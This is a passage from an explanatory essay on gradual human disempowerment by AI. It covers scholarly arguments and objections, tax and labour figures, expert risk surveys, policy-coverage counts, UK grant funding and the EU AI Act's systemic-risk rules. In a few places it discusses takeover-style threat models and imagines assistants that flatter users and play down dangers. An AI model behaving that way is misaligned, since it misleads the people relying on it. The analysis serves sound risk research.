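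Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss would be "global and permanent". They think it could plausibly end in human extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to live well and institutions might put those resources to other uses. They believe that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and they know of no concrete, plausible plan that would.

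### A state that lives on AI profits

One of their examples is a state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits and so has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. This might happen in a hypothetical country that taxes only wages, at 30%, and profits, at 20%. As AI does more of the work, income shifts from wages to the profits of AI firms and their customers.

| Wages as a share of national income | Tax from wages, as a share of national income | Tax from profits, as a share of national income | Share of revenue that comes from wages |
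|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% | 8% | 69% |
| 40% | 12% | 12% | 50% |
| 20% | 6% | 16% | 27% |
| 10% | 3% | 18% | 14% |

The public accounts show no crisis. Revenue falls from 26% to 21% of national income, but if AI has doubled that income, the state collects about 60% more than before. It can afford generous benefits for everyone who has lost a job.

But the citizens' bargaining position has weakened. At the start, a general strike would have cut off most of the state's revenue, including much of the tax on profits, because firms needed workers to make them. By the last row, a strike by everyone still in work would directly threaten only a seventh of revenue, while a few AI firms could threaten much of the rest by moving abroad. If voters want schools and the firms want power stations, the finance minister has a growing reason to side with the firms.

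The state also starts using AI to assess benefits, draft laws and police protests, so it employs fewer officials who might object. People who live on benefits have less money to give to parties, unions and newspapers. Each step is lawful, and many are popular. By the end, citizens still vote, but ministers can ignore them with few consequences.

The example leaves out sales taxes and keeps tax rates fixed. Its closest real precedents are states funded mainly by oil. Many of them give citizens little say, which fits the first premise. Norway fits less well, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in who pays for them, although oil never replaced Norway's workers, officials or soldiers.

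### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Writers on AI have usually pictured it as a sudden event. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, used "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this view the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

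| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems that each do local harm |
| Spread | Rapid, into nearly every part of society | Through particular groups of institutions, whose troubles then interact |
| Course | Accelerates in one direction | Wears down society's ability to correct itself |

Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and forged media have ruined public trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. In the cascade formula, the earlier harms have pushed R towards 1, and the attack is the initial failure.

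Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered, which makes the pandemic awkward evidence for her. She also accepts that researchers have yet to build and test models of how the different feedback loops interact. Her scenario therefore makes the accumulative path understandable but doesn't indicate how likely it is.

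Gradual disempowerment is accumulative in that many small changes add up, but it requires neither a cyberattack nor a collapse. Basic services could keep running and share prices could rise throughout, which would make it harder to notice than the disaster Kasirzadeh describes. Whether it counts as existential depends on whether people could ever regain their influence.

### Resistance and slow adoption

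People might prevent this loss of influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh all describe societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters have more recently demanded rules on AI through strikes and collective bargaining. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the weavers. Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be global, because the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions and will probably adopt AI at different speeds.

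Jedlička goes too far in claiming that both accounts contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Kasirzadeh's account allows for partial recoveries and includes citizens resisting surveillance, although governments respond with more of it. Historical resistance also offers limited comfort, since Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers. If the first premise is right, people will have more power to resist before AI replaces them than afterwards, so the speed of adoption matters a great deal.

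The main case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Developers have to turn new methods into products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage can only move so fast, so a large improvement in what models can do does not cause an equally large change in their effects. In slides on the essay, Narayanan predicted that for labour, "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." He and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

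In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stress the difference between having access to a tool and relying on it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on diagnoses, compared with 11% a year earlier. These figures are now old, and models have improved enormously since. But Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow effects even if abilities advanced quickly, so better models do not by themselves refute them. Even *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

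This objection is mostly about timing, and a gradual loss of influence could still happen slowly. Slowness might even make it more likely, since no single step would seem worth resisting. The claim that people will keep control of AI challenges the second premise, but Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what happens after the period they describe. They also take job losses, concentrated power and democratic decline seriously, but doubt that these would be existential.

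Davidson concludes that because the process is slow, most of the work can wait until it begins, when society will understand the problem better and have better AI to help solve it. That is sensible if people keep the power to respond. In the imaginary country, citizens could probably force a change when wages supplied half of the state's revenue. They would find it much harder when wages supplied a seventh, although the evidence would be much clearer by then.

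### Owners and voters

Davidson's main objection is that humans would still own the capital. If AI systems do all the work but earn no wages, all income goes to those human owners. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50%, and competition between easily copied workers may push the wages down to running costs. Rich humans would also decide which AI-made culture to pay for. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that everyone losing power even though developers have solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

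Defenders of the argument answer that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or a pension may have nothing to fall back on. Formal authority can also outlast real power. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, yet the King has little say in what it collects or how the government spends it. The comparison is imperfect because English kings lost much of their power openly, through civil war and revolution.

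The objection seriously weakens the claim that all people would lose their influence, but it has much less force against the claim that most would, which Davidson himself finds convincing. The distinction matters for policy because if a few dozen owners hold the power, governments can use competition law, taxes and wider share ownership against them.

Voters also have legal control, and they keep their vote if they lose their job. In the last row of the imaginary country's table, parliament could restore revenue to 26% of national income by raising the tax on profits from 20% to about 26%. The increase is modest, but it would be hard to pass because firms could threaten to leave.

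How much owners and voters can do depends on how strong competition is, and Davidson finds the paper too abstract on this point. Suppose AI-run companies start with 10% of a market and grow by 5% a year, while human-run companies grow by 3%. The AI-run companies will need about 114 years to reach half the market. If they grow by 13% a year, they will need about 24. Legislators would have many chances to intervene over 114 years, but fewer over 24. A law that binds every company in a country can remove the advantage of AI-run companies there, but it cannot stop rival countries from gaining an advantage.

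### Assistants that warn their users

If AI becomes very capable and does what its users want, it could tell them that they are losing control. Davidson doubts that presidents and heads of AI companies would give up their power while truthful, superintelligent assistants warned them against it. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so he thinks they could agree to hold back.

He compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better if neither cheats. Suppose that each side gets 3 points a round if both show restraint and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 5, and its rival then races for ever after. If a point in the next round is worth δ times a point now, restraint pays when

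3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which means when δ is at least 0.5. Leaders who care at least half as much about the next round as about the present one can therefore sustain an agreement. The calculation assumes that there will be a next round in which the victim can hit back. If one burst of racing wins a permanent lead, the threat of retaliation disappears and so does the reason for restraint.

The warnings might not reach people anyway. Davidson, stating the argument as strongly as he can, imagines companies selling assistants that flatter users and play down distant dangers because users prefer such assistants. People who had grown rich by handing decisions to AI would have a motive to dismiss the warnings as biased. Defenders of the argument add that a ministry's AI would probably serve the ministry, whose interests can differ from those of the minister or the public. Leaders could also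 understand the warnings and still accept a deal that keeps them powerful for life.

Honest assistants would still help, especially if ordinary citizens had them too. They would make people less likely to lose their influence without knowing it. They would do less to address the third premise, because a company may be unable to leave a race even if it knows the race is harmful.

### Work, taxes and dependence in late 2026

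The premise that AI can replace people has the most support so far. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours. The figure in March was 23%. This is one AI company's account of its own work, and adoption is likely to be fastest at AI companies.

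Call centres offer a more ordinary example. Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that industry employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, which suggests, but does not prove, that chatbots are replacing workers.

National figures show no general displacement of workers. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, whereas US employers normally lay off well over a million people a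 month. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. The count of AI layoffs could be too high or too low, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not mention it when they stop hiring. Jedlička observes that the true cause matters less politically than what the public believes.

States do not yet depend on taxing AI developers' profits, because the leading developers have few profits to tax. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was reportedly $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Chipmakers and other suppliers do pay tax on what they earn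 from the AI boom, but states are still far from being able to do without their workers.

These figures do not show whether institutions stop serving people they no longer need, or whether losses of human influence in the economy, culture and politics reinforce each other. Support for both premises still comes from history and reasoning. Low unemployment does not refute them, because the argument is about AI more capable than today's.

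### A risk without a regulator

Regulators usually have a product to inspect, a company to fine or a victim to compensate, but gradual disempowerment provides none of these. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that no single agent causes gradual loss of control and no single event defines it. In its model, capable AI becomes widely used and displaces people from jobs until they cannot afford basic necessities. Much of the work of managing the risk then falls to whoever manages AI's integration into society and makes sure that people's needs are met, rather than to developers.

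That work is spread across government. A labour ministry follows employment, a tax authority follows revenue, a competition authority follows market power and a media regulator follows broadcasting. Each might see a moderate, lawful change in its own field, and some would count changes such as faster benefit decisions or higher receipts from company profits as a success. An AI safety regulator that tested the models would find them doing what their owners had asked. Hardly any office has a reason to put these observations together, apart from the few public bodies that speak for future generations.

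Kasirzadeh calls the wider pattern "the risk fragmentation problem". Frameworks for social harms operate separately from those for catastrophes, and assessments of immediate risks rarely connect with analysis of long-term effects. For decisive risks, she proposes central control of the most advanced AI development, much as governments try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, as financial regulators do to track systemic risk.

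Such a network could start with figures that governments already collect, such as the share of revenue that comes from wages. It would be harder to measure how often officials overrule an AI system's advice, or to decide what level of any indicator should cause alarm. A monitoring body could do little by itself if an indicator reached that level, because only governments and legislatures can make the necessary decisions about taxes, welfare, ownership and limits on what the state may automate, and in the imaginary country the government is one of the institutions that have stopped needing citizens.

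## What governments write about and what they fund

Almost no office has the job of noticing a gradual loss of human influence, but governments can still write about such risks and pay people to study them. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked experts which AI risks worried them most, and separately recorded which risks appear in laws, bills and official guidance. Spending is harder to trace across countries, but in 2024 the British government created a fund specifically for AI risks that go beyond individual models. The fund's history since then is a fair test of that government's commitment.

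### The experts' ratings

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 people from 37 countries who work on AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the group. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

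The survey divided AI risk into 24 categories. For each category they knew about, experts estimated how likely each of five levels of harm was by September 2030, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The scale described ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
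| Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

Experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new safeguards against AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The survey did not specify those efforts, so experts may have had different policies in mind.

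Three categories tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. *Dangerous capabilities* are abilities such as deception, weapon design or self-copying that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or a system's own misaligned aims. *Competitive dynamics* means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The third is the deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. *Power centralisation*, in which AI concentrates power and wealth among those who control it, followed at 3.47.

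| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order within this group means little, but the effect of mitigations is more informative. Experts thought that reasonable efforts would cut the danger from competitive dynamics by more than half, but the danger from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. Saeri and colleagues caution that larger reductions may simply reflect higher starting points, but power centralisation started higher and fell less. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies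 that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

Each expert on the panel also picked the three risks that concerned them most, this time from all 24 categories regardless of their expertise. Power centralisation was the second most common choice, picked by 23.5% of experts, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Concern about how AI changes the distribution of power therefore extends beyond the people who specialise in it.

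### How far to trust the percentages

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a combined probability from these estimates, because they did not ask for one and the risks are probably correlated. An AI-designed pathogen, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

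The individual percentages also look high compared with other forecasts. Forecasting tournaments that counted only disasters with at least 800 million deaths estimated the probability by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of the gap must come from the definition, since a $100 billion loss is a far lower threshold. A pilot used a threshold of $10 billion until testers pointed out that some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

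Some experts seem to have misread the scale or attributed too much harm to AI. One defended a rating for false information by calling a $20 billion loss catastrophic, though the threshold was $100 billion. Another, writing about the loss of a shared sense of reality, counted the cost of the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths from disagreements over COVID-19. When Slattery (2026) announced the results in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if the question covered every source of risk and not just AI. If they barely changed, experts might be blaming AI for dangers that would exist without it. The study cannot test this because it included no comparison question.

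The panel was also not a random sample. The researchers invited 826 experts, directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Nearly four-fifths of the panel were from Europe or North America. People worried about AI are more likely to volunteer. Only those who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, so 68 people rated competitive dynamics and 80 rated power centralisation.

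General alarm would raise all 24 ratings, so it would distort the percentages more than the comparison between risks. A more serious problem for the comparison is that the survey suits some risks better than others. Five years is too short to capture harms that build up over decades, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find a severe attack easier to picture than a gradual social change, so the ratings probably understate slow risks. The survey also scored risks one at a time, a practice Kondor and colleagues criticised for hiding how risks affect one another. A panellist similarly called multi-agent risks "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk on their own.

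### What a thousand policy documents cover

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, October 2025) was a first attempt to sort policy documents by the risks they address. The MIT researchers worked with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which keeps an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards called AGORA. Reading the whole archive by hand would have taken too long, so they used a language model. According to CSET, they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had it classify more than 950 documents. An April 2026 update raised the total to over 1,000.

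The model scored each document from 1 to 3 on each of the 24 risk categories used in the expert survey. A document scored 1 if it did not mention the risk and 2 if it mentioned it briefly. It scored 3, or "good coverage", if it set out specific measures against the risk, usually in at least a paragraph. Describing a regulator's structure did not count as covering governance failure unless the document explained how the structure might fail.

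According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the documents most often cover the security of AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, privacy and transparency. The least covered risks are the welfare of AI systems, multi-agent risks, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, power centralisation and environmental harm.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact counts for 684 US federal documents dated between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table shows where the risks most relevant here rank among the 24.

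| Rank by mentions | Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security of AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| 4 | Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| 5 | Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| 6 | Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 |
| 9 | Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| 10 | Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 48 |
| 12 | Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Joint 17 | Misalignment | 38 | 10 |
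| 21 | Power centralisation | 21 | 1 |
| 22 | Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| 23 | Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |

More federal documents mention dangerous capabilities than mention unfair discrimination, and slightly more cover them well. This contradicts the simplest form of the complaint, that policy attends to present harms and ignores the dangers of more capable AI. A separate category, for systems that work less well for some groups of people, has good coverage in 32 documents, some of which may be the same ones that cover discrimination. Misalignment gets much less coverage, although experts rated it about as likely as competitive dynamics to cause a catastrophe.

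The complaint is much stronger for risks that come from AI changing the relations between people, institutions and other AI systems. Experts put power centralisation among the four most severe risks, yet only one document in 684 covers it well. Multi-agent risks are covered no better, and no document covers the devaluation of human effort well. That category is the closest to the economic and cultural parts of the argument about lost human influence.

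Competitive dynamics is the exception among systems-level risks, because more than a third of the documents mention it. Only 41 of those 251 documents describe measures against it in any detail, and some of the rest may not be about the risk at all. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tended to overestimate coverage in documents with governance-related language, and a bill that urges America to beat China in AI could easily resemble one that warns against racing.

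### What the counts leave out

Most documents in the full map come from the United States, and the detailed counts cover only its federal government. The counts don't show how a typical country treats these risks, and they omit the EU's AI Act, which has its own list of systemic risks. They also stop in January 2026, so they exclude later proposals by American lawmakers.

A larger omission is general law, since AGORA normally leaves out laws that apply to AI but were not written with it in mind. It would therefore usually exclude the rules that let an exchange pause trading in a crash, although these are among the best defences against a failure of interacting programs. Competition law could likewise restrain the concentration of power, and labour law could protect people whose work loses value. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet in every broad area of risk,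 fewer than 30% of the documents mention the sector. Finance is already heavily regulated, so Hung and colleagues do not conclude that it lacks regulation, but they doubt that general rules deal with every new problem AI brings.

The counts also measure attention rather than effect. A bill that never passed counts the same as a law in force, and a document can qualify even if it barely concerns AI. For example, one enacted measure is a flood-forecasting law's section on fellowships for hydrologists, which lists AI as a possible research priority.

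Errors by the language model are a further concern, because it was tested on only six documents and the MIT AI Risk Initiative has not yet finished a systematic check. If the model mainly errs by marking risks as covered when they are not, the true figures for power centralisation and multi-agent risks would be even lower. But it might also miss coverage, for example if a document describes a cascade of failures between automated systems in words that the model does not classify as multi-agent risk.

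The figure for multi-agent risks is low partly because teams of AI agents and the category itself are both recent. MIT's classification had 23 categories in 2024, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that it has since gained one for multi-agent risks. Officials drafting bills in 2021 were unlikely to write about a problem that researchers had not yet listed separately.

Researchers' own risk frameworks had similar gaps. In 2024, FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reported that 63% of the frameworks in MIT's collection covered unfair discrimination and only 12% covered competitive dynamics. Frameworks can only be compared roughly with bills, but American officials do not appear to have lagged behind researchers on competitive dynamics.

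*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a partly different result. One person scored 21 laws, standards and company policies against 29 kinds of risk, from 0 if a document did not address the risk to 3 if it included both measures and a way to enforce them. The average score was 0.64. Alignment and control scored relatively well, at 1.04, while economic and societal risks were almost entirely unaddressed. Eleven subjects had almost no coverage, including macroprudential regulation of AI, which is oversight of AI's effects on the stability of the whole financial system.

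Misalignment probably scores better there than in the federal counts because the sample includes AI companies' safety policies, which had the strongest coverage of risks from the most advanced models. The scores are one person's judgement, but economic and societal risks again rank near the bottom. Because the scorer, sample and scale all differ from MIT's, this makes it less likely that the MIT result is a quirk of its method.

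### Risks that fit existing law

The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that coverage may depend on how long policymakers have discussed a subject, whether technical or legal tools exist for it, and how directly it fits established regulatory concepts. For example, an official drafting an AI bill can borrow definitions, duties and penalties from existing privacy law, which a regulator already enforces, but there is no legal definition of a harmful interaction between AI agents to borrow.

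Established legal categories plausibly explain only some of the differences in attention between AI risks. They could account for why privacy, security and discrimination get more attention than multi-agent risks. But environmental law is old and detailed, and only 38 federal documents mention the environmental harm AI does, two of which cover it well. Competition law is older still, yet power centralisation gets even less attention. Racing between AI developers ranks fourth even though it fits no established legal category.

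A defender of the explanation could reply that officials leave environmental harm and market power to existing laws. Existing law would then explain both why AI documents discuss privacy and why they do not discuss monopoly. An explanation that fits both high and low coverage explains little unless it also predicts when officials will copy an old law and when they will rely on it.

Hung and colleagues add that established categories such as privacy and security are likely to get more operational detail. This is true in absolute numbers, but only 26% of the documents that mention privacy and 22% of those that mention security cover the topic well, compared with 33% for dangerous capabilities. Fitting a familiar legal category seems to do more to get a risk mentioned than to get it a detailed rule.

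Two of their other suggestions fit the pattern better. The first is that power, inequality and the value of human work raise questions about who should gain and who should lose, on which the parties rarely agree. That would explain why officials avoid these subjects even when relevant law exists. The second is that policy is thin where no one is clearly responsible for the harm, which the expert survey supports for multi-agent risks. Saeri and colleagues cite the responsibility of infrastructure providers, the companies that supply computing power, as a disagreement that more data would not settle. One panellist thought these companies highly responsible because agents' messages pass through their services. Others could reasonably blame whoever built the agents, and a legislator who wants to impose a duty has to choose who bears it.

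### Britain's fund for systemic AI safety

Britain founded the first government AI safety institute in 2023 to test advanced models. The following year, the government announced a new grants scheme in *Systemic AI safety fast grants* and acknowledged that the institute had so far concentrated on how models themselves could be misused or cause accidental harm. It added that the danger models pose also depends on "the systems and infrastructure in which they operate". Kondor and colleagues made a similar complaint six months later.

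At the AI summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024, the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, also promised up to £8.5 million in grants for this research, according to the government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. Researchers might, for instance, study how to stop fake images on the platforms that spread them instead of in the models that make them. The best proposals could receive more funding to become longer projects.

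The first phase opened in October 2024, under a new government. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* said this phase was worth £4 million and the rest would follow "in due course as further phases are launched". Grants were for up to £200,000 over 12 months. The call for applications described them as seed grants and promised "more substantial awards" in later rounds, according to a copy published by C2D3, a data-science centre at the University of Cambridge.

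The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* records that the institute received more than 300 applications for systemic AI safety grants, which outside reviewers cut to 82, and funded 20. The institute defined systemic AI safety broadly, as work on the societal risks of using AI "beyond the capabilities of individual models", and the funded projects reflect that. They include projects on clinical oversight of language models, the privacy effects of cameras in smart glasses and similar devices, and AI in judicial decisions. All three could be valuable, but researchers could do much of that work by studying one kind of product.

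Judging by their titles, three of the 20 projects are mainly about how AI agents interact. The researchers proposed to study agents in competitive and cooperative games (Edinburgh), agents that run telecoms networks (Leeds), and cooperation in groups of agents (King's College London). At £200,000 each, the three projects would have received at most £600,000 in total. A few others have a systems-level element, such as a Nottingham project on how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them.

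By May 2026, the government had not announced the later phases it had promised. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page then described the application window as closed and the 20 projects as under way, and gave the programme's objectives in the past tense. It did not mention the other £4.5 million or the more substantial awards. The government may have spent that money on similar work elsewhere.

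### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. It continued its work on systemic safety under the new name by funding the 20 projects, including some on workers' skills and misinformation. But its next scheme, the £5 million Challenge Fund that opened on 5 March 2025, would focus on areas critical to national security, such as the misuse of AI, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

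The Challenge Fund still left some room for research on systems-level risk. Its call for proposals mentioned that AI failures in financial markets, hospitals and energy grids could cause "systemic disruptions", and it was open to ideas outside the priority areas. A researcher interested in herding among trading agents could have applied, but the project would have had to compete with work on cyberattacks and on ways to stop people from bypassing a model's safeguards. The earlier scheme, by contrast, had reserved money for the wider effects of AI.

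The institute also funded work on long-term risk after it was renamed. It launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on aligning advanced AI systems, with £15 million (My Research Connect, *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*). By March 2026, the first round had grown to £27 million for 60 projects, with grants of up to £1 million, and a second round was expected that summer (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*).

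| | Systemic AI Safety Grants, first phase | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Total | up to £4 million | £27 million |
| Projects | 20 | 60 |
| Average grant | up to £200,000 | £450,000 |
| Applications | over 300 | over 800 |
| Next round | promised, but none listed by May 2026 | expected in summer 2026 |

The alignment round was nearly seven times as large as the first phase of the systemic grants, and more than three times as large as the systemic scheme's full £8.5 million. A shortage of interested researchers does not explain the difference, because only about one application in 15 succeeded in the systemic scheme and one in 13 in the alignment scheme, based on the application figure in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026).

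Part of the £27 million came from companies and foreign governments, so the institute's own share could be much smaller than the total. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, and other backers included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes. The grants also leave out some British spending on systems-level risk, such as the Bank of England's funding for its own simulations of herding. A larger budget for alignment does not prove that systems-level research is neglected, because good alignment research may cost more or matter more.

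The grants show that long-term risk research fared better than systems-level risk research within the same institute. Alignment research, which mostly deals with the behaviour of individual models, attracted partners and grew. The programme on wider effects began with an official admission that the institute had paid them too little attention, and two years later it had not gone beyond its first phase.

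Outside funders may be part of the reason. An AI company benefits directly from research that makes its models more controllable, because customers want models that follow instructions. It gains less from research into how its agents interact with other companies' agents, because its rivals would share the benefit. Such research therefore depends more on public money. The £4.5 million that Britain set aside for later phases would have more than doubled the programme's budget.

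## Systemic risk in the European Union's AI Act

Britain paid researchers to study systems-level risks, but no company had to act on their findings. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes legal duties based on "systemic risk", so it is a direct test of whether the law requires action on long-term and systems-level risks. The term comes from finance, but the Act defines it differently.

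### From bank runs to AI models

During the bank runs of the 1930s, local failures spread through the whole financial system. As Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh recount in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026), research on those runs led to one of the most cited definitions of systemic risk, by Kaufman and Scott, as the risk that "an entire system" breaks down rather than only some of its parts. After the 2008 crisis, a 2010 EU regulation defined it as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Both definitions are based on a failure's effect on everyone else, regardless of how large or sophisticated the first bank to fail is.

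The AI Act ties systemic risk to one kind of product, general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the "most advanced" models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products that other companies build on the model.

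The Act's definition of systemic risk keeps the idea from finance that failures spread, since it requires that the risk can propagate across the value chain. But a risk can meet the definition without threatening to break down any system. The definition also excludes the breakdown of an entire system if the AI involved lacked high-impact capabilities.

Which risks count as systemic depends heavily on how the word "specific" is read. If it refers to a type of harm, almost nothing qualifies, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or spread disinformation. Almost every risk would qualify if the word referred to any ability that advanced models happen to have, such as writing text. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broad reading but conclude that the law currently supports counting a risk if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.

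Even that reading leaves room for argument, as shown by hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. Hacker and colleagues cite rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now old models. Since the newer model makes fewer errors per answer, the risk does not look specific to advanced AI. But if people ask the older model a million questions and the newer one ten million, the number of false answers rises from 400,000 to 2.9 million. Whether a regulator sees the problem as shrinking or growing therefore depends on whether it looks at each answer or at society as a whole. The financial definition requires looking at society, but the AI Act does not specify which to use.

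### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Officials can identify the most advanced models by the amount of computation used to train them, which is quicker than arguing over definitions. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, they presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A processor that performed a quadrillion (10¹⁵) of these every second would take about 317 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 such processors would take about 12 days.

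Engineers often estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training one with 8 billion parameters on the same text takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold.

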